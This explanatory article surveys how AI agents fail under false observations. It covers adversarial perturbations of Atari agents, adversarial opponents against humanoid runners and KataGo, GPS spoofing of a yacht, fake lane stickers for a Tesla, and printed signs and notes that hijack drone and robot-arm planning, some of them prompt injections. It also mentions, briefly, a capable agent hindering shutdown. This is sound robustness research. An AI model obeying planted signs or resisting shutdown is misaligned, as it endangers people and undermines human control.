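# Competent and incompetent failure in AI agents given false observations

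## How to tell flailing from competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action. Examples include a program that plays video games, an aircraft's autopilot and a language model that books flights through a web browser. When the information is false, because a sensor is broken or somebody has tampered with it, the agent can fail in two ways. Its actions may no longer serve any goal well, which is called incompetent failure, or flailing. In competent failure, the agent works as skilfully as before but reaches an end that nobody intended.

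The distinction matters for repair as well as for risk. Engineers can help a flailing agent by making its skills more robust to strange inputs, but the same work on an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal may only help it reach that goal sooner. Both failures often have the same immediate result, which is that the intended task is not done, so it takes some care to tell which one occurred.

### State, observation and policy

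The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The state, s, is the true condition of the world. The observation is what the agent receives about it: pixels, a position reading, a web page, the output of a software tool. The policy, π, is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which the agent turns observations into actions. An observation attack puts a manipulation, ν, between the world and the agent, so that the agent's action a depends on ν(s) and no longer on s:

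a = π(ν(s))

The notation follows Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their attacker changes what the agent observes but not its policy, and the environment still evolves from the true state s. Their example is a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are slightly off, a route that would be safe from the reported position can take the car into a wall. Real attackers need not respect any limit on the readings they fake, but they restrict theirs to a permitted set, typically readings close to the true one, because the mathematical problem becomes trivial if the attacker can show the agent anything.

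Zhang and colleagues note in their proofs that a fixed policy π and a fixed adversary ν can be merged into a single policy. Someone who sees only the true states and the actions therefore cannot tell whether an agent is following a sound policy on false observations or a different policy on accurate ones.

### Why a bad score settles little

An agent's score on the intended goal, though the natural measure of failure, does not distinguish flailing from skilful pursuit of another goal, because the agent scores badly in both cases.

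The score can even mislead as a measure of skill, by ranking the best policy below a random one. Zhang and colleagues describe a toy world with three states, in which the attacker reports state 1 as state 2 and reports states 2 and 3 as state 1. The policy that is optimal under honest observation then collects no reward, because each of its actions suits the reported state but is wrong for the real one. A random policy still collects some reward, because it ignores its observations and so the attack doesn't affect it.

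A score well below chance suggests that the agent has some skill, since agents rarely miss every time by accident. This clue is seldom available, because in most tasks worth automating, random behaviour already scores close to zero and an agent can't do much worse.

It can also be hard to tell whether a language model failed because it lacked an ability or because it didn't fully use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate the height of a toy block from noisy measurements, and then to build the tallest possible tower, which required measuring the blocks first. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, estimated heights reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was part of building a tower. Often they took too few measurements.

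### Two axes instead of one

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposed a way to tell the two failures apart. Researchers had usually treated robustness as one number, the share of its performance that a system keeps in unfamiliar situations. Mikulik suggested two axes, "something like" capabilities and alignment. In a new situation, a system can lose its capabilities and break, or it can keep them and competently pursue an objective other than the one its designers selected it for. The later literature calls the second failure goal misgeneralization and traces it to training that taught the agent the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit Mikulik and a paper by Hubinger and colleagues with perhaps the first explicit statement of the distinction.

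Mikulik thinks competent failure is generally more dangerous than incompetent failure, because a sufficiently capable agent might, for example, hinder human attempts to shut it down. Langosco and colleagues argue more broadly that an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable agent threatens only accidents. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to actions and a learned estimate of how much reward each outcome brings. A better world model will probably reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the reward estimate is biased, it can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more effectively towards the wrong outcome.

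Mikulik concludes in the post that robust capabilities are good only to the extent that robust alignment matches them, and that for some systems "we'd rather the system get totally confused in new situations" than stay competent and pursue the wrong objective.

This carries over only partly to agents with false observations. Mikulik was describing a system that has learned a wrong objective, but an agent can also fail competently by pursuing the right goal on a false picture of the world. That kind of failure gives the agent no reason to resist correction, because seeing the true picture helps it reach its own goal. Skill still takes the agent further in the wrong direction, though. Whether confusion is preferable also depends on what the system controls, since flailing may only lose a game for a game-playing program but may kill the passengers of a plane on autopilot.

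The two axes also don't correspond neatly to two causes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and then plan how to reach them. It accepts the split between skill and goal as a sensible abstraction from behaviour, but argues that false beliefs about which targets are reachable contribute to both kinds of failure. Such an agent misjudges what it can do, so it also favours targets it should have rejected.

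### The objection that skill and goal cannot be separated

Mikulik conceded that his axes had no obvious measure. Participants in the discussion below *2-D Robustness* raised a deeper problem. Suppose a robot plans poorly, and an observer infers its goal from its behaviour by assuming that it plans perfectly. The observer will infer a goal that differs from the one the designers put in and that the robot pursues faultlessly, so every failure of skill will be counted as a failure of goal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes a similar point. Any behaviour maximises some utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), even that of a creature that only twitches on the ground, provided that somebody writes the function to fit the twitches.

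Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's policy alone doesn't determine what it wants. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns that reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward. They then list three trivial explanations that fit everything the agent does. The agent may want nothing and act by fixed habit. It may want exactly the actions it takes and choose them perfectly. Or it may want to avoid exactly those actions and choose as badly as possible.

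A preference for simple explanations does not remove the difficulty, because the trivial decompositions are among the simplest. More observation does not remove it either. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in every state, and the ambiguity remains. Resolving it requires what they call normative assumptions, about the reward or the planner, which no amount of observation can supply.

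The reply in the discussion below *2-D Robustness* was that the theorem rules out the naive method, but people routinely have additional information. They can often tell whether a colleague is incompetent or working toward a different goal, and they can experiment on a machine-learning model, for instance by changing the prompt or by fine-tuning (a short further round of training).

The reply is right about practice but gives experiments somewhat too much credit. Changing a prompt or repairing a sensor reveals more of the policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Fine-tuning does add information that the policy does not contain, because it shows how quickly the network learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses this in its provisional definition of capability, which counts a model as capable of a task in a given setting if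 it can be tuned to perform the task well there with little training compared with learning it from scratch. Even so, the investigator has to assume which goals are worth considering. This is easier for artificial agents, because somebody wrote down the intended goal, somebody kept the training data, and an attacker's aims can usually be guessed, so a short list of candidates will cover most cases. An agent can then be judged competent only relative to that list. The investigator should write the list before looking at the behaviour, because a goal made up afterwards can be fitted to any behaviour, even twitching.

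Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent can pursue a goal without representing it internally or desiring it, and the discussion below doesn't require either.

### Three tests

The other-goal test is a comparison. Does the agent score well on some goal other than the intended one, measured against an agent that acts at random and against an agent trained for that other goal? The result fits on a simple scale:

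(agent's score − random agent's score) ÷ (trained agent's score − random agent's score)

A value near 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and a value near 1 means it does as well as a specialist. Everitt and colleagues use a fraction of the same form for the goal the model was given, but the top of their scale is the score the model would reach if it made full use of its own capabilities, which they estimate from its performance on subtasks. A commenter below Mikulik's post had suggested a related approach, which was to infer a goal from the agent's behaviour, train a fresh system to do equally well on it, and count the training steps this takes.

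Other researchers measure how well a goal predicts the agent's actions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, its goal-directedness is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2 and the maximum for a single two-way choice. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the figure drops to 0.19, and if it moves at random, the figure is 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it, so a mouse that never gets the cheese because an attacker has mirrored its view still scores 0.69. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes a related approach. It compares the probability of drawing a policy when sampling near-optimal policies for randomly chosen rewards with the probability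 of drawing it when sampling policies without regard to reward.

Langosco and colleagues used a small grid to check that this kind of calculation separates the two failures. They treated every accessible square as a possible goal and computed the probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent rather than an unoptimised device. A policy that reliably walked to the square where the goal had been during training, although the goal had since moved, received 0.9999. A policy that had memorised one route and behaved randomly away from it received 0.0674. They acknowledge that the method is difficult to apply in large environments, where it is hard to say which goals are possible and the computation soon becomes intractable. A rough comparison has to suffice in those environments.

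In the restoration test, the investigator gives the agent the true observation again, replacing ν(s) with s and leaving the policy π unchanged, to see whether the agent corrects itself. If it now pursues the intended goal, the fault lay in what it was shown, but if it carries on as before, the fault lies in the policy. Recovery does not prove that the failure was competent, because an agent that flails only when its camera image is corrupted will also recover. The true observation can also come too late, since the car may already have hit the wall, and an agent with a memory may still rely on earlier false observations. A cleaner experiment starts again from the same situation and gives the agent true observations throughout.

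The steering test checks whether the attacker must keep correcting the agent or can mislead it with a single lie. This matters because the other-goal test scores the policy and the manipulation together, so some of the skill it measures may be the attacker's. If one fixed lie is enough, the agent itself competently reaches the wrong goal. If the attacker chooses a new lie at every step to suit what has just happened, the policy may contribute little more than predictable reactions. In this second case, called steered failure, the attacker picks the goal and keeps adjusting the observations until the agent's actions reach it. In intermediate cases, the attacker only needs to adjust the observations occasionally.

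### Three warehouse robots

An invented example illustrates the tests. Three robots each have ten parcels to take to door A, and none of them delivers any there. Someone has stuck a patterned film over the first robot's camera, and it leaves one parcel at door B, one at door C and eight scattered on the floor. An intruder has shifted the second robot's map so that the label "door A" lies over door B, and it delivers all ten parcels to B. The third robot has accurate sensors, but door A was always on the left during its training, so it learned to go to the left-hand door. In this building that is door B, and it delivers all ten parcels there too.

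Suppose a robot moving at random leaves one parcel at each door on average, and a robot trained to deliver to a particular door takes all ten there. On the intended goal, all three robots then score (0 − 1) ÷ (10 − 1), or about −0.11, but the tests distinguish between them.

| | Scattering robot | Shifted-map robot | Left-door robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-goal test, for door B | (1 − 1) ÷ 9 = 0 | (10 − 1) ÷ 9 = 1 | (10 − 1) ÷ 9 = 1 |
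| Restoration test | Film removed: delivers to A | Map corrected: delivers to A | Nothing false to remove: still delivers to B |
| Steering test | The film needs no adjusting, but leads to no goal | One shift of the map suffices | No attacker |
| Kind of failure | Flailing | False-belief failure | Goal misgeneralization |

The mark of 0 for door B does not by itself show that the scattering robot is flailing. The investigator also has to test other candidate goals, such as door C or the charging point, and a verdict of flailing holds only until someone thinks of a goal that fits better. The verdict also covers only what the robot does behind the film, not what its network could learn. If an hour of extra training on filmed images corrected the robot's behaviour, *Goal Misgeneralization* would count it as capable all along.

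The other two robots have the same delivery record, and only the restoration test can tell them apart. One needs its old map back, and the other needs retraining. A careless check can hide this difference. If the manager moves the left-door robot to a building where door A happens to be on the left, it will deliver all ten parcels and appear to be fixed.

A fourth robot has a correct map, but an attacker falsifies its position reading every second and nudges it back whenever it strays from the route to B. Like the robot with the shifted map, it delivers ten parcels to B, gets a mark of 1, and recovers as soon as the readings are accurate. But if the attacker stops halfway, the shifted-map robot still takes the remaining parcels to B, while the steered one turns round and heads for A.

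## Game-playing agents whose play collapses

The clearest cases of incompetent failure come from games. Since 2017, researchers have altered the observations of agents that play well, often by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the agents' scores have usually fallen a long way. Many of these attacks are untargeted, meaning the attacker wants the agent to play badly but doesn't care how.

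### How an untargeted attack works

Suppose that an agent plays a video game from the image on the screen, x, and that the attacker has a copy of its network. For each image the network gives every available action a weight, and the agent tends to take the action with the most weight. The attacker calculates how the weight of that favourite action would respond to a slight brightening or darkening of each pixel, and then shifts every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction makes the favourite less likely:

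x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here J is a penalty that grows as the favourite action loses weight, and its gradient, ∇J, lists how strongly J responds to each pixel. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took this formula, the fast gradient sign method, from research on image classifiers. The agents in their experiments receive four images of 84 by 84 pixels at a time, or 28,224 numbers. Each shift alone has almost no effect, but the shifts can be tiny because there are so many of them and the attacker chooses their directions so that the effects add up.

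Other attackers try to lower the expected score directly. Many agents have a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward an action will bring. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, shift the observation in the direction that most lowers the critic's estimate. Only the acting network receives the false observation. The critic still evaluates actions using the true one, so the attack finds actions that are bad in the agent's real situation.

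The basic attack takes only the current step into account, which limits the harm it can do. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid on which the best and worst squares both lie beyond the same gap. An attacker who always pushes the agent away from its favourite action makes it less likely to go through the gap, and so tends to keep it from the worst square. To do the most harm, the attacker would have to plan ahead, letting the agent act correctly at the gap and misleading it afterwards.

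### Scores under attack

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that played the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. None of the three training algorithms they used produced an agent that withstood the attack. With an ε of 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, scores fell by half or more in many cases. Neighbouring shades in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so saving the altered frame as such an image would erase a change of 0.001. Changes calculated on another network that had learned the same game also worked, though less well, so the attacker did not need the agent's own network.

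Those agents are old, but later experiments have confirmed the result and added a useful control. Qiaoben and colleagues compared an untargeted attack of the kind Huang and colleagues used with random noise of the same size. Their average scores for agents trained with A2C, a common learning algorithm, were:

| Game | No noise | Random noise | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 13,564 | 14,394 | 193 |
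| Pong | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| Space Invaders | 634 | 459 | 109 |
| BeamRider | 15,222 | 14,939 | 280 |

Random noise did little damage except in Space Invaders. The attack eliminated almost all of the agent's score in Qbert and BeamRider, and in Pong it took the agent from a perfect win to the worst possible loss.

Simulated robots held up somewhat better. A four-legged robot called Ant, which earns its score by walking forward, averaged 5,861 points without interference, 5,528 with random noise and 1,648 under an untargeted attack. To push the average below zero, Qiaoben and colleagues used a targeted attack. They trained a separate policy to score as low as possible, then altered Ant's observations so that it imitated that policy, and its average fell to −841. This result is closer to steered failure than to flailing. Most of the lowest scores in their experiments came from this method, so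 an extremely low score may be a sign that an attacker steered the agent.

An untargeted attack may not make an agent flail. In one Pong example, Huang and colleagues let the attacker change a few pixels by a lot instead of all of them by a little, and the calculation produced a fake ball below the real one. The agent missed the real ball and lost the point. If it moved its paddle to meet the fake ball, it was playing correctly based on a false observation, which is false-belief failure, but a single frame isn't enough to tell whether it did.

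Researchers have since tried to harden agents by training them under attack, with partial success. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that Korkmaz found in 2023 that even the most robust Atari agents of the time remained susceptible. Schott and colleagues found that training HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, against attacks of one fixed strength protected it at that strength but not at much lower or higher ones. *Admissable* (2026) removes single sensor readings from three simulated robots. Agents that had practised with randomly chosen readings missing seemed robust, but they still did badly when the most important reading disappeared. Tests have also become harsher. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) judges each agent by its worst result against three families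 of attack, all of which the attacker must train before use.

The effect also occurs in physical robots. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch in view of a robot arm's camera cut the arm's success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another, with 50 trials in each condition. The paper describes the failures as "incorrect object interactions", which could mean that the arm fumbled or that it competently picked up the wrong object.

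### Opponents that win by lying down

Outside the laboratory, an attacker can rarely edit the numbers an agent's network receives. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) whether an attacker could do as much damage just by behaving strangely where the agent can observe it.

The victims in Gleave and colleagues' experiments were simulated humanoid robots that play simple contact sports. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out, and in Sumo Humans a wrestler wins by staying upright after the other has fallen. Each victim observed its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints, and had trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze the victims and trained new opponents against them for 20 million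 steps, rewarding the opponents only for winning.

The blocker trained this way never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86 per cent of its games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal one. Gleave and colleagues then masked the runner's view of the blocker by replacing the blocker's joint positions with fixed values typical of the start of a game.

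| Share of games the blocker wins | Runner observes the blocker | Runner's view masked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Blocker that lies down | 86% | 1% |

Masking hurts the runner against a normal blocker, because the runner can no longer react to the blocker's attempts to get in its way. The blocker on the ground gives it almost nothing to react to. That blocker affects the runner only through the numbers describing the blocker's joints, which disrupt the runner's control of its own body. When the mask replaces them with numbers that often appeared in the network's training, the runner can run again, so it had kept its skill but couldn't use it while receiving the strange input.

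This reverses the restoration test. The blocker really was lying on the ground, so the runner's observations were accurate, and a false observation restored its play. The attack therefore did not give these victims a false picture of the world. They belong with the other cases because the attacker influenced them through what they observed and they collapsed in much the same way.

The other games gave weaker results. A wrestler that lies down loses at once, so the adversarial wrestler learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over 88 per cent of the time while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling wrestler won only 62 and 45 per cent of matches, fewer than the best ordinary opponents did. In the shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper never stood up either and beat most kickers, but some kickers were so unreliable that goalkeepers moving at random or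 not at all won up to half of their games. The method worked much less well when Gleave and colleagues replaced the sumo humanoids with four-legged robots, which have fewer joint positions for an attacker to manipulate.

Nobody has run the other-goal test on these victims, but it is hard to name a goal, apart from the blocker's victory, that a runner serves by falling over. It seems better to ask whether the attacker specified anything beyond the victim's defeat, because counting the defeat itself as a goal the runner competently reaches would make every successful attack a competent failure and the distinction useless. Gleave and colleagues specified nothing beyond the victim's defeat.

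Gleave and colleagues also tried extra training as a remedy. After the runner practised against the blocker on the ground, that blocker's win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10. A newly trained blocker then won at least as often as the old one originally had, but by lying flat and tripping the runner. Because this blocker physically obstructed the runner, they take the change as a sign that the training did protect the runner against confusion.

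### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, failed in a much narrower way than the runner, whose whole performance collapsed. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, the number of positions examined per move.

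In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo and let them consult its network to predict its replies. These opponents can change what KataGo observes only by placing stones and passing. The strongest opponent won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it plays well beyond human strength. With ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the opponent loses to human amateurs.

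The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones. To find the fault, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activity was similar up to a certain layer and then diverged strongly in a few places, which suggests a narrow weakness. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games.

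Whether this counts as flailing depends on how much of the game one considers. Over two hundred moves, KataGo plays confidently and skillfully but relies on a wrong assessment of one group. This resembles false-belief failure, except that the program observes the board correctly and misjudges the position itself. In the few moves before the capture, it fails to answer a threat that a beginner could learn to meet.

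Two other tricks suggest that KataGo can fail both competently and incompetently. An early opponent of Wang and colleagues won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too soon, which ends the game. Human players would normally agree to remove the opponent's hopeless stones before counting, and KataGo would then have been ahead. Under the computer rules that its developers had trained it on, those stones stay and KataGo loses the surrounding territory. Its pass therefore looks like sound play under human conventions. By contrast, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found an opponent that wins 91 per cent of games, at 512 visits, by inducing KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo needs to recapture one stone afterwards, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it. The gift would be pointless even without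 that rule, so this failure is closer to incompetence.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues later tested a KataGo network from May 2024, which had practised this way for much longer, and a new opponent won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. They also trained KataGo over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new opponent, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender, then beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

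Most of these attacks were variations on the ring. They look almost alike to a person, and one simple defence works against them all, but KataGo's training on one variation carried over poorly to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains against itself, because an opponent that shares a blind spot will rarely exploit it.

### Why the attacks produce collapse

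An attacker who aims only to lower an agent's score will usually make it flail, because an agent can play badly in far more ways than it can play skilfully towards some other goal. The attacker's calculation stops at whichever bad action is easiest to induce, and nothing coordinates one bad action with the next. Schott and colleagues point out that disturbances also compound over time and can leave an agent stuck in a region it cannot escape.

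Unfamiliar input alone rarely causes collapse, although the usual explanation is right to add that the altered inputs lie outside what the network learned to handle. Networks handle most strange inputs tolerably, so an attacker has to search for the ones they handle badly. When Gleave and colleagues examined the activity inside their victims' networks, opponents that moved at random produced patterns almost as abnormal as the adversarial ones did, but won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found a similar gap with simulated robot arms. In an experiment where the attacker aimed at a chosen action, the arms failed 23.5 per cent of tasks normally, 39.5 per cent with an ordinary patch in view and 100 per cent with an optimised one.

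How often the agents flailed in these experiments therefore depends heavily on the attackers' goal, and it is weak evidence about how agents fail when the attacker wants something more specific. It may also exaggerate the danger from accidental faults. Small random errors resemble the noise that had little effect on most of the Atari agents, although losing a single crucial sensor, as in *Admissable*, can be much worse.

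Low scores in a simulator also don't measure how much damage a collapse would do elsewhere. Schott and colleagues give the example of an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. The agent can lose nearly all its information for a while in open country and recover, but the same loss on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible. Wang and colleagues warn that failures like KataGo's could have dire consequences in automated trading or self-driving vehicles.

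## Autopilots that follow a false position or a false lane

The simplest competent failure can occur in an autopilot with no neural network. The autopilot compares the vehicle's position reading with where the vehicle should be, and steers to reduce the difference. If the reading is wrong, the autopilot can have the right goal and steer as skilfully as ever, but still take the vehicle to the wrong place.

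### A yacht on a parallel track

In June 2013, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin and two graduate students tested this as guests aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. Ships get their position mainly from GPS satellites. The civil signals have no encryption or authentication and follow a published format, so a transmitter can imitate them. The team's device was about the size of a briefcase. *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (UT Austin News, 2013) reports that its counterfeit signals were faint at first and slowly overpowered the real ones in the ship's receivers.

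*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, is the team's own paper. The captain had to keep the yacht within 200 metres of a planned line. The team made the reported position drift sideways at half a metre per second, as if an ocean current were pushing the yacht. The captain steered against the drift, and each correction took the yacht itself further from the line. Once it was 200 metres off, the team raised the rate to two metres per second. At 700 metres they held the error constant, and the yacht continued on a track parallel to the one on its chart.

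No alarm sounded on the bridge. The ship's wake curved clearly and the people aboard could feel the turn, but "the chart display and the crew saw only a straight line", Humphreys told UT Austin News.

The test conditions differed from those of a real attack. The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* notes that the captain and crew knew what was going to happen and that the ship was out of sight of land. Knowing about the test should have made the deception easier to notice, but with no land in sight, the crew had little to check the chart against.

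A person did the steering here, but the case is still relevant to automatic steering. On a large ship, an autopilot typically holds a compass heading, and either a person or a further control system adjusts that heading to keep the ship on its line. Bhatti and Humphreys describe the person and the control system with the same equation.

### The offset calculation

Let x be the ship's true distance to the right of its planned line, r the distance it should have, and d the offset that the attacker adds to the reading. The reported position is then x + d. The controller drives the difference between the reported and the desired position to zero:

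(x + d) − r = 0, so x = r − d

Suppose the ship should be on the line (r = 0) and the attacker sets d = 500 m. The ship settles at −500 m, to the left of the line, while the chart shows it on the line.

A real controller always leaves some error, ε, so the true position is r − d + ε. If the attacker's offset is 500 metres to the left, a helmsman who lets the reported position wander by 200 metres either way will be between 300 and 700 metres left of the line. A better controller, which holds the reported position to within 10 metres, reproduces the offset more exactly and will be between 490 and 510 metres left.

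The controller in Bhatti and Humphreys' model responds to the sum of past errors as well as the present error, a common refinement that stops a steady current from holding the ship to one side. The ship therefore ends up on the attacker's line even in a current. Without the sum, the values in their simulation imply that a cross-current of half a metre per second would leave the ship about 22 metres from where the controller was aiming.

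The calculation also explains why the crew had no warning. A crew would normally judge how well a ship is keeping its course by the distance between its reported position and the planned line, and the controller reduces that distance to zero.

If the attacker stops, d returns to zero and the ship returns to its planned line under the same equation, so the failure should pass the restoration test. The result of the steering test is more mixed. The attacker must track the real ship, because each false position is the true one plus the offset. But as long as the offset changes slowly compared with the ship's steering, its schedule can be fixed in advance, whatever the ship does. The attacker chooses the destination, but the ship's own controller guides the ship there, so the case is closer to false-belief failure than to steered failure.

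### Stickers that looked like a lane

A lane-keeping car works similarly, but it has to find the lane in a camera image. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two attempts to interfere with lane keeping on a Tesla Model S, neither of which required breaking into the car's software.

The researchers first tried to stop the car from detecting a real lane line. This worked only with patches around the line, which they thought a driver would notice, so they concluded that the lane recognition was robust. They suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines.

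They then tried the reverse, using a few small stickers on the road at an intersection to create a false lane. The car treated the stickers as a continuation of its right-hand lane line and followed them towards the oncoming lane. Keen Lab describes a single test scene and gives no count of trials, so the test shows that this could happen but not how often. The researchers say that misleading a car can be more dangerous than making it fail to recognise the lane. They also link the error to a strength of the system, since a detector that can recognise a lane from fragments may accept fragments that belong to no lane. That is plausible, but they did not compare the car with one that had a weaker detector.

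The car's cameras, unlike the yacht's receivers, were working correctly. The stickers they showed really were on the road, but the network mistook them for a lane. Whether this counts as a false observation depends on what counts as part of the agent. If the agent is only the steering system, it responded correctly to a false reading from the lane detector. If the agent includes the detector, it misjudged an accurate image, much as KataGo misjudged its ring of stones.

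According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla replied that the demonstration was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should be prepared to do so. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, still called the research "solid work", the South China Morning Post reported. Tesla's reply is partly convincing, since a driver can see where the lane goes, whereas the yacht's crew had only the chart. But it assumes an attentive driver, and it would not apply to a driverless car.

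### Robots that read signs

Some newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to choose a vehicle's or robot's next move. Because these models can read, an attacker can show them false written statements.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o and a smaller model, InternVL. In one simulation, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs. It always chose the safer roof until the researchers put a "Safe to land" sign on the hazardous one, after which it chose the hazardous roof in 92 per cent of runs. In another task, a drone was looking for a police car. GPT-4o identified a civilian car as the target in 92 per cent of tests when the car had a false police label, and in none when it did not. Both are false-belief failures, because the model still looked for a safe roof or a police car and acted sensibly given the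 false sign or label.

Tests with a small real vehicle are harder to classify. GPT-4o chose to drive towards an obstacle in 4 per cent of tests without a sign, and in 88 per cent when the obstacle carried a sign with an instruction to proceed. In one case, the model wrote that there was a risk of collision, but that the sign meant it was safe to move forward. If this explanation accurately describes how the model made its decision, it had detected the danger but gave the sign more weight.

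False signs don't always work. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by giving them photographs of a table with a printed note on it and asking them to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. GPT-4o planned what the attacker wanted in 27.0 per cent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4 per cent and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0 per cent. Notes that only labelled a basket, such as "Default fruit basket", never succeeded. A note claiming that a calibration update had disabled the correct basket succeeded in 89 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and 82 per cent with Gemini.

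The difference is probably due to what each task left the model to work out. The operator had already told the model which basket to use or how to choose one, so a label added nothing it needed. The landing drone, however, had to find out which roof was safe. Similarly, a model that believes a basket is out of order has a good reason to use another. Many of the other successful notes gave orders, which is prompt injection and can work without the model believing anything false. In 99.9 per cent of the successful attacks, the model's stated reasoning referred to the note.

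The models also do not trust every sign. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a driving model commanded to drive ahead followed a billboard's instruction to turn right, but kept driving when it met a genuine "Road Closed" sign.

These experiments mostly test planning, and no arm moved in Samarakoon and colleagues' study. Attacks on robots run by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, have more often destroyed the robot's skill. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* describes a patch designed both to confuse the arm about which object was meant and to make its path more curved, so some of the failures it caused were probably fumbles. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise optimises the pattern on a ball in the robot's workspace to push the arm off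 its normal path and make it fail.

A patch can also cause a failure between competent and incompetent. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a printed patch gave the attacker reliable control of a real robot arm, but only to stop it working. The patch drove the arm to an action the attacker had chosen, where the arm stayed still. When the researchers removed the patch, the arm resumed its task, and when they put the patch back, the arm returned to the chosen action.

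Making a robot arm complete a different task is harder than making it fail. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the attackers tampered with the training data, so the fault lay in the policy as well as in what the arm observed. When they triggered the attack, a real arm failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 trials but completed the attackers' task in only 46. Without the trigger, the arm still failed its instructed task in 32 of 80 trials.

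### Why the skill survives

An agent keeps its skill under false observations when they are coherent over time and within the range the system was built to handle. Coherence matters because x = r − d, so the ship has to move sideways as fast as d changes. If d jumped by hundreds of metres from one second to the next, no ship could follow it, and the captain would see nonsense on the chart. Bhatti and Humphreys therefore limit both the speed and the acceleration of the false drift. The attacks on Atari agents lacked this continuity because the attacker calculated each altered frame separately.

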